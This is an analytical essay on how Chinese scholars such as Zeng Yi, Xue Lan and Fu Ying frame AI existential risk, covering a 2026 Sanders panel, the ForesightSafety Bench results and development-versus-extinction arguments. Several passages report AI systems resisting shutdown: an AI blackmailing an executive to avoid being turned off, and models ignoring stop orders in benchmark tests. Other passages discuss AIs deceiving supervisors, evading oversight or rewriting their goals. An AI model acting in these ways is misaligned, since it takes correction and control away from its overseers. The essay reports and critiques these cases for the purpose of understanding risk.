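David Krueger of the University of Montreal told the inbox story on 30 April 2026, at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill. Tsinghua University gives the meeting's title as "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". The other three speakers were Zeng and Xue Lan, who both took part from China, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript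 and some of the hostile reaction. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's hopes of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Tegmark thought the risk was much higher than 20 per cent if companies carry on without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50 per cent if nobody acts. Zeng agreed that the danger was real but gave no number.

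Zeng came close to supplying the missing step when Sanders asked how AI could escape human control. He said it depends on whether people let AI make the decision in the first place, and whether they can still tell when and how to intervene. With older AI and the first language models, a person looked at the output and decided what to do with it. Newer systems work so fast that people may not spot a danger before it is too late. On this view, AI gains lethal power because people give it that power, or because they keep a veto but have no time to use it.

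Zeng also said they might hand it over because companies want the public to believe that their products understand, and sometimes even that they have feelings. One journalist told him they did not believe him when he denied this. People who think a machine understands them will trust it with more, and Zeng said this misunderstanding alone could cause a catastrophe, even without superintelligence.

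The handover would matter most for nuclear weapons. At the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, Zeng told the Council that humans must always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and that AI cannot be trusted as a responsible agent in such decisions. He gave the same reason as in the essay. According to the summary on UN Web TV, he described current AI as information-processing tools that only seem intelligent. Afterwards he told the *Global Times*, in a report that Village Voice News reprinted, that every weapon system with AI in it needs sufficient, effective and responsible human control.

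The record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) shows that António Guterres, the secretary-general, took a similar position at the same session, asking governments to agree that human control over nuclear weapons should never be withdrawn. Zeng opened his briefing with the good that AI could do for peace. He suggested that countries use it to detect disinformation instead of producing it, and to defend networks instead of attacking them. By 2026 he thought everyone agreed about nuclear weapons, and he told Sanders that the world now needed concrete measures that engineers could implement.

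If people delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, a machine's mistake could cause mass death, though even a full-scale nuclear war might leave survivors. Other routes to catastrophe don't fit Zeng's argument about delegation as well. A rule against delegation would not stop a terrorist who asks an AI for help with a pathogen, because he makes every decision himself. Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI learned that it would be shut down at five o'clock, found evidence in the company's email that the executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to tell his wife. Nobody had delegated the shutdown decision to the AI, but it did have access to the email, and companies grant AI agents that sort of permission every day. Zeng is right that control depends on what people delegate, but they may have to worry about permissions much more ordinary than control of missiles.

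### Gödel, Turing and perfectly safe AI

Zeng told the panel that it may be impossible to create an AI that is 100 per cent safe. He called this a scientific fact and traced it to the mathematics of the early twentieth century. The German mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to find rules for all of mathematics that were free of contradictions and could settle every question, along with a mechanical procedure for telling which statements follow from the rules. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any set of rules that is free of contradictions and covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or refute from those rules. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that the mechanical procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist.

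Turing's result is the more relevant to software, and the halting problem is the easiest way to see why. Some programs finish and others run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect checker, which takes any program with any input and always reports correctly whether the program will finish. A mischievous programmer could then write a contrary program:

- It takes the code of some program and asks the checker whether that program would finish when given its own code as input.
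- If the checker answers "finishes", the contrary program runs forever.
- If the checker answers "runs forever", the contrary program stops at once.

When the contrary program is given its own code, it runs forever if the checker answers that it will finish, and stops if the checker answers that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

A perfect safety checker cannot exist either. Adding a missile launch to the end of any program that has nothing to do with missiles makes a new program that is dangerous if the original part finishes and harmless if it runs forever. A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever launch a missile could therefore tell whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, which Turing showed no program can solve.

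Turing's theorem rules out a single test that gives the right answer about every possible program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. It is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will stop, and engineers have proved much harder things, such as that the core of a small operating system does what its designers specified. A regulator could also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and refuse a licence whenever it does. That would keep some safe systems off the market but never let a dangerous one through. So Zeng's conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, and his own "maybe" was more accurate than "scientific fact".

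Zeng could still be right for more ordinary reasons. Proving that an AI is safe would require an exact definition of harm and a mathematical description of everyone and everything the AI might affect, and nobody has either. Researchers also can't reliably read a model's aims from its billions of internal numbers. Krueger said he had asked a workshop of researchers whether anyone thought this problem was solved, and nobody raised a hand. Tegmark has stopped working on it because he thinks people are much closer to building AI they could lose control over than to understanding it. These gaps are better evidence for Zeng's worry than Gödel's theorem is, but the science is young and could improve.

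Whether perfect safety is impossible or only out of reach for now matters in practice, because the October 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely. If "safely" meant with mathematical certainty, and certainty were impossible, the prohibition would last forever. Zeng seems to mean something looser, since he spoke of superintelligence that is "safe enough" and of a chance to "maximize the level of safety before we move up". Governments approve airliners and nuclear reactors in much the same way, by deciding how small a risk must be before they accept it.

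### AI as a mirror

After Tegmark's blackmail story, Zeng explained such behaviour by calling AI a mirror of human society. He said his institute had found 94 classes of safety threat, each with a counterpart among humans, because AI had learned them all from human data. He predicted that AI would be able to use every kind of bad behaviour people have ever shown, but said it had not yet invented any of its own.

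*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) describes the set of tests behind this number. Zeng is the last of the paper's 21 authors. Of the 94 classes, 30 concern harmful content such as hate speech or instructions for fraud, and five concern AI agents that act on their own. Another 35 cover newer problems, with seven each for robots, scientific research, social behaviour, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risk. The remaining 24 are specific to industries such as finance and health care.

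The researchers obtained their questions in three ways. For risks that no existing test covered, they wrote sample cases, drawing on laws, technical standards, game theory and social psychology. They had a language model produce variations and checked the results by hand. To test some social behaviour, they altered ordinary exam questions. For flattery, for example, they added a line in which the user claims to believe a wrong answer, and checked whether the model agreed. For familiar risks, they took questions from older tests, had a model sort them into the new categories, and removed the poor ones by hand. They ran the tests on 22 models from American and Chinese companies and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade most of the answers.

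None of this shows that AI copied its faults from people. The 94 classes are headings the researchers chose, not 94 threats they found. Some correspond to human vices such as bluffing, fraud and manipulation, which is hardly surprising because the researchers drew on game theory and social psychology when they wrote the cases. Others fit badly, such as one that tests whether misleading text in a photograph can confuse a model and another that concerns AI's use of electricity and water.

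Even a perfect match would not establish the cause. Tegmark reminded the panel of an old prediction by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that a sufficiently intelligent AI with almost any goal will resist being shut down, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. If he is right, an AI could learn to resist without any human examples. Testing the two explanations would require training similar models with and without the human examples and comparing them, which the benchmark does not do. The answer matters because removing human wickedness from the training data would help a lot if Zeng is right, but much less if Omohundro is.

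The benchmark is more useful for its results on loss of control, although they are hard to interpret. The table gives failure rates in per cent for five of the models, where lower is safer. The scenario questions test, among other things, whether a model would resist shutdown or gather resources for itself. The interruption test checks whether a model obeys an order to stop partway through a long task. The average covers all seven classes of catastrophic and existential risk, including the scenario questions but not the interruption test.

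| Model | Loss-of-control scenarios | Ignores an order to stop | Average, catastrophic and existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | 10 | 100 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 7 | 2 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 50 | 33 | 56 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 (ByteDance) | 93 | 17 | 68 |

GPT-5.2 has a perfect score on the questions about control and the worst possible score on the order to stop, while ByteDance's model has nearly the opposite results. Perhaps a model can answer every question about shutdown correctly and still not shut down, or perhaps one of the tests doesn't measure what it is supposed to. The scenario scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so they seem to be based on only about thirty questions per model.

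Tong and colleagues conclude that risks such as power-seeking accelerate as models become more autonomous, but their averages for catastrophic and existential risk suggest that the trend is not simple. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61 per cent, against 15 per cent for the newer GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63 per cent, against 28 per cent for its successor. The newer models are more capable but gave fewer dangerous answers, probably because their developers trained them to. That is good news if the models act in line with their answers, but the interruption test gives some reason to doubt that they do.

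### An altruistic superintelligence

Sanders also read out a 2023 statement by Zeng. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes it in a collection of expert statements from both countries. Zeng said that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, and asked why it should be kind to people if they are not kind to other forms of life. He thought the biggest obstacle to coexistence lay in humans rather than in AI.

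Tegmark used a similar comparison as a warning, telling the audience to go to the zoo in Washington and see which species is in the cages. Zeng said he saw "a very different picture". In his view, if people treated animals with more compassion, AI could learn compassion from people, and humans, AI and other species could live together in what he calls a symbiotic society. He thinks a superintelligence could turn out "super evil" or "super altruistic", and that people still have a chance to influence which.

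Zeng's fullest account of this is *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). One of his 15 co-authors is Yang Yaodong of Peking University, who signed two of the dialogue statements. The paper starts from a problem with the usual way of training AI to behave, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. This method stops working once the model knows so much more than its raters that they can no longer tell good answers from bad. Some researchers want weaker AI to supervise stronger AI instead, but the stronger AI might deceive its supervisor or lose any motive to keep learning from it.

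The proposal therefore has two parts. The more conventional part is external oversight, in which automatic tools would look for cases where an AI's values differ from people's, find the cause and correct it. Humans would set red lines and make the final decision.

The other part is to build a conscience into AI, in stages that imitate how morality developed in mammals. The proposal follows an account in which mammals first cared for their young and then gradually extended that care to mates, kin and the group. An AI would begin with a sense of self, including awareness of its body, its abilities and how its actions affect others. It would build on this to develop theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, and then empathy, so that another's suffering affects it somewhat as its own would. Moral intuition and moral reasoning should follow. Developers would have to do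 this early, while AI is still controllable, much as parents teach a small child.

Zeng thinks present AI is dangerous because it understands nothing, so he plans to build machines that do understand. To explain the difference between understanding and processing information, he cites the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. Before training, AI contains neither good nor evil, and human data puts both into it. Developers now try to make it know good from evil, but Zeng thinks they cannot succeed with a system that only processes information. His group has tested some of these ideas on simple AI agents. The agents put others first in dilemmas where their own interests were at stake, which the researchers describe as a first demonstration.

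Zeng and colleagues argue that humans would have to change as well. They see no logical reason why a superintelligence should keep to conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They therefore propose that people and machines develop their values together, with draft principles for each side. For example, humans should respect the privacy of AI, and AI should ensure safety and accept constraints.

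A clever manipulator needs most of the abilities this plan would give an AI. Zeng and his co-authors concede that an AI could use its theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, to deceive people and evade oversight. They cite research in which language models had already planted false beliefs in others. They would therefore keep external oversight as well, but they wanted a built-in conscience because they expect human oversight to fail against a superintelligence. If it did fail, nobody would be able to tell whether the conscience was weak or faked. A sense of self would also give the AI a reason, which a mere tool lacks, to resist being switched off.

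Mammals are not an entirely reassuring model either. Human empathy is strongest for family and friends and has not stopped people from keeping pigs in cages. Mammals also evolved to care for companions they needed, but a superintelligence might not need humans.

The idea of shared values also leaves people without a fixed standard for judging whether an AI is still on their side. A sufficiently persuasive superintelligence could win them over to its goals, whatever they were, and to them this would look much like successful co-alignment.

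Zeng and his colleagues call their principles "a very initial design" and admit that nothing guarantees harmony between humans and a superintelligence. They say that failure on either side would mean failure overall. At the Sanders panel, Zeng said that an altruistic superintelligence would require a scientific breakthrough. He said he was not against powerful AI but thought the current design might be wrong.

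## Beneficial and sustainable development as a frame for AI risk

Several of the scholars who signed the warnings also believe that people should judge and manage AI risk as part of making AI serve human and sustainable development. Zeng drafted a list of AI principles that fits this development framing four years before he signed the extinction statement. The list puts superintelligence last, after jobs, consent and training.

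### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the Beijing AI Principles in late May 2019. BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* gives the full text and names Zeng as lead drafter. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the principles on the day of release. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) also lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers. The principles have no legal force, so the endorsers took on little obligation by supporting them.

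The fifteen principles fall into three groups:

- Seven concern research and development. AI should benefit humanity and the environment and respect privacy, dignity and freedom. Developers should make systems more reliable and controllable, think of people whom AI products usually neglect, and set up open platforms so that nobody monopolises data.
- Three concern use. Users should know enough to operate a system as its designers intended, and people whom it affects should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data. They should also get training to help them adapt to AI.
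- Five concern governance. Governments and companies should be cautious about uses that could greatly affect employment, cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race", revise rules as the technology changes, and write more detailed guidelines for each field. The fifth is "Long-term Planning".

In a principle on long-term planning, Zeng and his colleagues encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. This was fairly early for a text that big companies endorsed, as the best language models of the time could barely stay on topic for a page. But the principle contains no red lines and makes nobody responsible for stopping anything. It covers extinction only by implication, since an AI that killed everyone would not always have benefited society. A company could endorse it without considering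 extinction.

Another of the principles recommends governance that matches AI's current state of development, partly to avoid hindering proper use. A regulator could take this as a reason to put off regulating superintelligence until somebody is close to building it.

### Counting AI research against the SDGs

The principles give no way to tell whether AI benefits humanity and nature. Zeng later used the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) as a measure. These are 17 goals that UN members adopted in 2015 to meet by 2030. They cover areas such as poverty, health and climate, and have 169 targets.

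In June 2022 Zeng said his team had found that only about one per cent of the English-language scientific literature on AI related directly to the UN Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), according to Zhang's *Analyst seeks bigger role for AI in development* (2022), a report in the state newspaper *China Daily*. Health and education were well covered, and Zeng noted that both offer large financial incentives. He saw growing use of AI for clean water, gender equality, cities, and peace and justice. Marine life, life on land and international partnerships got little attention, and he thought AI researchers had done too little about climate change.

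An earlier count sounds more encouraging. *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2019) reviewed all 169 targets and found published evidence that AI could help with 128 and hinder 58, so at least 17 targets must be in both groups. This is compatible with Zeng's result, since he counted what researchers work on and the 2019 paper counted what AI could affect. But the paper gives every target the same weight, so a slight improvement in one counts as much as a disaster in another.

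Neither count could include the risk of extinction. The goals, such as those on food and education, presuppose that humanity survives, and no one would be left to publish evidence that AI had caused human extinction. Anyone who judged AI by the SDGs alone would miss the extinction risk that Zeng signed statements about.

Zeng fills part of this gap by treating safety as something countries need in order to develop. At a workshop in Hong Kong in April 2025, he argued that helping countries build up their AI should include helping them govern it safely, as well as providing infrastructure and data, and he saw wide gaps between countries in their ability to govern it safely (China Daily, 2025). He also argued that companies can pursue goals that bring benefits soon, while governments should lead on long-term goals that serve the public, such as biodiversity. By this reasoning, governments should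 also lead on preventing extinction, since that is a long-term public goal.

### Xue Lan on agile governance and the AI divide

Xue approaches the subject from public policy. At the Sanders panel in April 2026, he said international cooperation on AI risk was fragmented and not very effective, and gave three reasons. The risks are uncertain, so people may not see them coming. The technology changes much faster than the rules (the "pacing problem"). Geopolitics makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design effective safeguards together. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Xue's institute, I-AIIG, sets out his answers.

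Agile governance is his response to the pacing problem. The phrase dates back at least to June 2019, when the science ministry's expert committee, which Xue chairs, made it the last of eight principles, as DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* shows. Xue described it to Sanders roughly like this:

1. Regulators give up on writing accurate and comprehensive rules. They act quickly, accept some holes, and fill them later.
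2. Officials and companies stop playing cat and mouse and work together to find and reduce risks.
3. Regulators avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, except when there is clear danger to the public interest.

Suppose a new companion chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it. An agile regulator would publish short interim rules within months, ask the company what its data show, and get it to limit late-night use. If this turned out to be the wrong remedy, the regulator would change the rules the following year. It would impose heavy fines only if the danger was clear, for example if the bot encouraged children to harm themselves.

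This works because the harm is visible and the regulator gets a second try. It is much less suited to loss of control. If an AI system copied itself onto thousands of computers and nobody could remove it, the regulator might not get a second try. Xue's exception for clear danger would allow strict measures in advance, but only if somebody recognised the danger in time, and he had just told Sanders that people may not. A regulator could set some limits beforehand, such as a ban on releasing any model that can copy itself unaided, and stay agile about everything else. Xue has signed statements that call for red lines of this kind, so he probably doesn't expect agility to be enough.

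Xue sees the AI divide, the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it, as a worry in its own right. He called it "frightening" to imagine a few countries and companies having the most powerful tools while everyone else has nothing. He wants China and the United States to help other countries develop their AI, and said this was in the two countries' own interest.

Xue's concern is partly about fairness, but the divide could also become an existential risk. If a few companies permanently held all the power that advanced AI brings, most of humanity would have no say over the future. Xue didn't go this far, but he told Sanders that if one country is not safe, nobody is. A more ordinary risk is that a country without competent regulators or engineers may be unable to stop criminals from using AI there against people elsewhere.

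Closing the divide has dangers too, because it gives more people access to powerful tools. Zeng's demand that countries build up safety governance along with their AI partly addresses this, but training a competent regulator takes much longer than downloading a model. A report on global AI governance from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing organisation whose AI safety programme Zeng co-leads, similarly pairs safety with development. It has one chapter on ensuring safety, including against major global risks, followed by one on ensuring inclusion, which covers the development gap.

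Records of Xue's remarks differ on how welcoming he was towards AI. In his institute's transcript, he calls AI a change that people must learn to "embrace", while in Pekingnology's version he says they must learn to "cope with" it.

### Safety as a global public good

A public good is something that people can't easily be kept from enjoying, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. The eradication of smallpox is an example. No country can be shut out of a world without smallpox, and Brazil's safety from the disease doesn't reduce Kenya's. But every country benefits whether or not it helped to pay, so each has a reason to let others pay.

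Some AI safety work fits this description well. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every developer in the world can use it. The description fits badly when a company fixes faults in its own product, because the work mainly benefits that company's customers and the company can keep the method secret.

According to Singer and colleagues, Xue led the drafting of a working report on AI safety as a global public good, which several Chinese institutions published in July 2024. He signed the Venice statement on the same theme two months later. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) gives the scientists' reasoning in Chinese, which is that nobody yet has the science to control advanced AI and a catastrophe could affect all humanity, so countries must share the work of preventing it. The scientists use the language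 of shared benefit to discuss extreme risk, so the development framing doesn't have to avoid the subject.

The phrase suits China for other reasons too. It gives Chinese scientists grounds to ask for a part in safety research abroad, and poorer countries grounds to ask for help they can't pay for. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the idea is useful by comparing AI with climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

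These comparisons matter because public goods differ in how many countries must contribute. One successful vaccine is enough, whoever invents it, but smallpox would have survived if a single country had let it spread. Research on controlling AI is like the vaccine, and rich countries could pay for it by themselves. Restraint is like eradicating smallpox, because if every developer but one refuses to build a system that nobody can control, the last one can still endanger everybody. Calling safety a public good is a strong argument for funding research, but it doesn't explain how to make the last developer stop.

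### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open models

Fu would start with the rivalry between governments. In her February 2025 opinion piece, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, she counts this interference as a third level of concern about AI safety, alongside the risks of present applications and those of future AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Political rivalry hinders efforts to deal with safety risks. It can also make accidents more likely, because rivals hide their accidents, ignore each other's warnings and hurry. Fu describes China's attitude to cooperation as relatively calm, but as a former vice minister of foreign affairs she was unlikely to blame Beijing.

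Fu Ying had argued for cooperation in Paris on 10 February, at a side event of the French government's AI summit. *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from CISS, her centre at Tsinghua, lists Bengio among the other speakers. The two disagreed about open-source models, which outsiders can study and alter. Fu said that openness gives people a better chance to find and solve problems, and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio answered that criminals can use open models too, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT, as BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports.

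Both were right, because openness makes faults easier to find, as Bengio admitted, but harder to remove. When someone finds a security flaw in ordinary open-source software, the developers publish a fix and most users install it because they want to be safe, but a terrorist who has downloaded a model that explains how to make a pathogen will keep the old version.

Fu's argument for open source is therefore strongest for models that can't do much damage. A hospital in a poor country can run an open model on its own computers without paying an American company or sending it patients' records. This is the sort of benefit Fu had in mind when she wrote that open source fits the Chinese belief in developing AI for people. She acknowledges that openness carries risks, and the pre-release tests that Yao and others called for in London would keep most of the benefits.

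### A six-month halt judged twice

Someone who cares only about extinction would judge the six-month halt in the 2023 pause letter solely by whether it would make extinction less likely. If the halt lowered the chance by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 of the eight billion people alive, on average. But this person would support it even if it saved only eight lives on average, because on this view its other effects don't count.

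The development framing also counts the benefits lost to delay. Suppose, using invented figures because nobody knows the real ones, that the next generation of models would save 100,000 lives a year through better diagnosis and new medicines. A six-month halt would then lead to 50,000 more deaths. If the halt lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it would save an expected 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people, a net gain of 30,000 lives. If it lowered the chance by only one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000, a net loss of 42,000.

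| | Extinction risk alone | Development framing |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of carrying on | The death of everyone | The same, plus fraud, lost jobs, damage to nature and perhaps a wider AI divide |
| Harms of halting | Only those that make extinction likelier, such as a reckless developer taking the lead | The same, plus delayed medicines and lost income |
| Who would decide | Probably the few governments that have leading developers, advised by safety researchers | Ideally all countries through the UN, with companies helping to work out the details |

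The development framing doesn't necessarily count against a halt to training. Existing models would stay in use, and many of the benefits for poor countries come from these or from small specialised systems. In Madagascar, for example, a non-profit has used a weather model from the Chinese company Huawei to extend forecasts for fishermen from three days to ten. A halt to training the largest language models would not have affected this. A halt might even narrow the AI divide for a while by letting countries that are behind catch up. A permanent prohibition would sacrifice much more, because it would also rule out any benefits that only superintelligence could bring.

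The two approaches differ more over who decides. Extinction would affect everyone, so everyone has a claim to be consulted, but a person who fears it within a few years will want a fast decision from the few governments that can enforce one. Zeng wants the UN at the centre. In *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), the text of his briefing to the Security Council, he asks the UN to set up a framework that leaves no one behind. Nearly 200 governments would probably take longer to agree on a halt than the halt would last. But in a lecture in November 2025, Zeng said that global AI governance was at risk of failure and suggested agreeing on specific solutions instead of a unified model, according to *Zeng Yi*, an account from Yenching Academy, a graduate college at Peking University.

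### Whether the framing dilutes the warning

People who think extinction is likely can object that the development framing draws attention away from it by grouping it with lesser concerns. An official with fifteen principles to follow can report good progress by working on the easy ones. The framing also gives developers a respectable reason to go ahead, since almost any model will benefit someone.

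Some evidence suggests that scholars ask for less when they speak at home. Zhang Ya-Qin had twice joined calls for a third of research budgets to go to safety, most recently in May 2024. At a forum in Shanghai that July, he suggested ten per cent, according to Concordia AI (2024), though he still warned of existential risk from AGI in the same speech. He may have thought ten per cent more realistic. But the audience can't fully explain the lower figure, because the law professor Ji Weidong supported a third at the same event.

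The usual reply is that steady development requires safety, so no one has to choose between them. The history of nuclear power offers some support for this. Italy closed all its nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident, although the reactor was in the Soviet Union and of a different design. A bad enough accident with one company's AI could similarly shut down the whole AI industry, so even selfish developers have a reason to care about safety, including their competitors'.

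This is a good argument for preventing accidents that people survive, but a much weaker one for preventing extinction. A developer who sees a one per cent chance of killing everyone over ten years also sees a 99 per cent chance of ten profitable years, and may well accept the risk. Survival may require much more safety than a developer needs to keep customers and regulators calm and grow steadily.

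Zhou Bowen proposes a more specific rule, that safety should keep pace with capability. He calls it the "45-degree law", after the line on a graph along which the two rise equally. If safety falls behind, developers should presumably slow down until it catches up. But nobody has a unit for measuring safety, let alone one that can be compared with capability, so a laboratory could pass a few more tests and claim that its safety had caught up.

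Xue is more candid than the officials who deny that AI development and governance conflict. At the Shanghai forum, he said there were contradictions between the two, and that geopolitical competition and the speed of progress were making them worse. His proposals included more money for safety research.

### Who holds both views

Zeng combines the two views most openly. In the same Security Council briefing in which he asked the UN to leave no one behind, he said that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction, according to the UN's *Artificial Intelligence*. In his November 2025 lecture, "Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All", he told students that nearly half of the SDGs were at risk of falling behind schedule and that AI could speed them up. He then said, in answer to a question, that present AI already poses "substantive threats to humanity".

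His evidence on that occasion was weaker than usual. He described what he called a true case of a military AI, ordered to eliminate targets at all costs, that tried to attack the officer who wanted to stop it. This closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and then withdrew, saying it was a thought experiment.

If someone who talks about development also thinks there are AI systems nobody should build, however useful, that is a good sign they take extinction seriously. By Zeng's account, he and Xue joined the call to prohibit superintelligence, and Fu signed the Beijing red lines of 2024. All three see development as the purpose of AI, but they don't think it justifies every risk.

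Others give development more weight or leave extinction out. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the two draft AI laws, told the Shanghai forum that a risk-based approach has limits and that China was pursuing a values-based one, which meant separating immediate risks from uncertain future impacts. She called China a "leading follower" whose rules need to foster AI while making clear who is legally responsible for harm. This approach doesn't deny that AI could cause extinction, but it makes the question easy to postpone.

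Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, emphasised speed. The title of his preface to WFEO-CEIT's *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI* (2024) presents governance as a way towards "Better and Faster Development of AI" for the SDGs. This suggests that he did not expect faster development to end in disaster, though he may have been thinking of weaker systems. Vocabulary and a reputation for putting development first are both poor guides to an academic's views on such risks. Gao Wen, who has such a reputation, discussed the risks of AGI in his speech at the Shanghai forum.

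## Scholars who put development first or question extinction warnings

At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao responded to essays about the pace of AI that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, had published two days earlier. Both had said that their companies had slowed some of their own work. Gao said that "development is paramount" and opposed "restrictions that hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relayed a report from the *South China Morning Post*.

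### What Gao Wen's exception concedes

Gao wants regulators to focus on making AI trustworthy. According to the Free Press Journal, he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits and on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Yao and the other signatories worry about much the same systems. The Beijing red lines of 2024 would prohibit AI that improves itself without human involvement or deceives its creators, and an AI that could rewrite its own goals might do either. Gao therefore accepts that some AI could escape its makers' intentions and that the state should restrict it, but he disagrees with supporters of a slowdown about whether this danger justifies holding back all other AI.

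How much Gao conceded depends on what counts as a design limit. Developers have limited control over what a language model will be able to do, and they sometimes discover unplanned abilities when they test it. If any unplanned ability exceeds the design, the exception covers every leading model, and Gao has agreed to restrict all of them. If he meant only explicit limits, such as an instruction to stay inside a test computer, the exception covers fewer models, including some that already exist. Both outlets paraphrase this part of his remarks, so his exact words may have been more precise.

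Regulators would also need to spot such systems in time. Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, warned that the companies behind the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. Suppose ten new models are ready for release and one of them could rewrite its goals. With a reliable test, a regulator could stop that one and allow the other nine, so Gao's rule would slow development very little. Without one, the regulator must either hold back all ten, which is the kind of slowdown Gao opposes, or release all ten, including the one that could rewrite its goals.

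Amodei's views are closer to Gao's than headlines suggest. His November essay proposes limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Gao's exception would probably also cover an AI that chose its successor's goals. But according to Faisal, Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities, and Gao would presumably object to a delay for everyone.

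"Trustworthy" could also be a demanding standard. He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a forum in Shanghai that AI should never become a black box and stressed that people should be able to explain, verify and trace what it does, according to Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*. No current large language model fully meets that standard, so a regulator who enforced it strictly might delay development for much longer than Amodei's 90 days.

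### Gong Ke and the comparison with aviation

Gong Ke, who spoke at the same forum as Gao, wants evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He said AI is an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. His model was civil aviation, where companies keep innovating under strict safety rules. He also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. In *From digital to embodied intelligence*, an interview with Lin and Chen published that July, Gong had said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China was not seeking competition with anyone.

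Aviation is a good model, but it supports slowing down more than Gong suggests. A new airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator certifies it. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China's own aviation regulator was the first in the world to ground the aircraft, before investigators had finished and without waiting for market forces. Markets are also a poor guide to a danger that falls mostly on outsiders, because a company that caused a catastrophe could lose at most everything it owned, while the damage might be a thousand times larger.

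The state news agency's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), shows little of the disagreement over pace. It quotes university leaders on healthy and sustainable development and mentions neither Gao nor the American essays.

### Dong Ting on who defines the risk

Dong Ting, who writes for Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, began from a puzzle. If AI threatens everyone's survival, why do countries sign joint warnings and then go straight back to competing? Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, answers that defining the risk has itself become a form of competition. The argument runs roughly like this:

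1. Nuclear weapons have dangers that anyone can measure, such as blast and fallout. Nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction what the greatest AI risk is.
2. Each country can therefore stress the risk that suits it. American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics, where they have experience as regulators. China calls safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.
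3. Companies and academic professions do the same. Anthropic, for example, promotes methods in which it claims special expertise.
4. Anyone who gets their own definition accepted as the scientific consensus gains influence over markets and rules. Warnings therefore lead to rivalry instead of cooperation.

Dong doesn't dismiss the danger. "Acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality," Dong writes, and still considers technical research and contingency plans essential. Dong also applies the argument to China, which makes it more persuasive than the usual complaint about American motives. Instead of one global framework, Dong would let different systems of governance compete and learn from one another.

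History suggests that vague definitions are not the main obstacle to cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union could measure blast and fallout well, but they still built tens of thousands of warheads. Climate science is increasingly solid, as Dong says, but countries still argue about who should cut emissions. Governments compete largely because each fears losing ground if it holds back, and an agreed definition wouldn't remove that fear.

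Having competing systems of governance also works better for some risks than for others. If France adopts a bad rule on chatbots for children, Brazil can learn from the mistake, but no country could learn from a rule that led to human extinction.

### Di Dongsheng on two paths for AI

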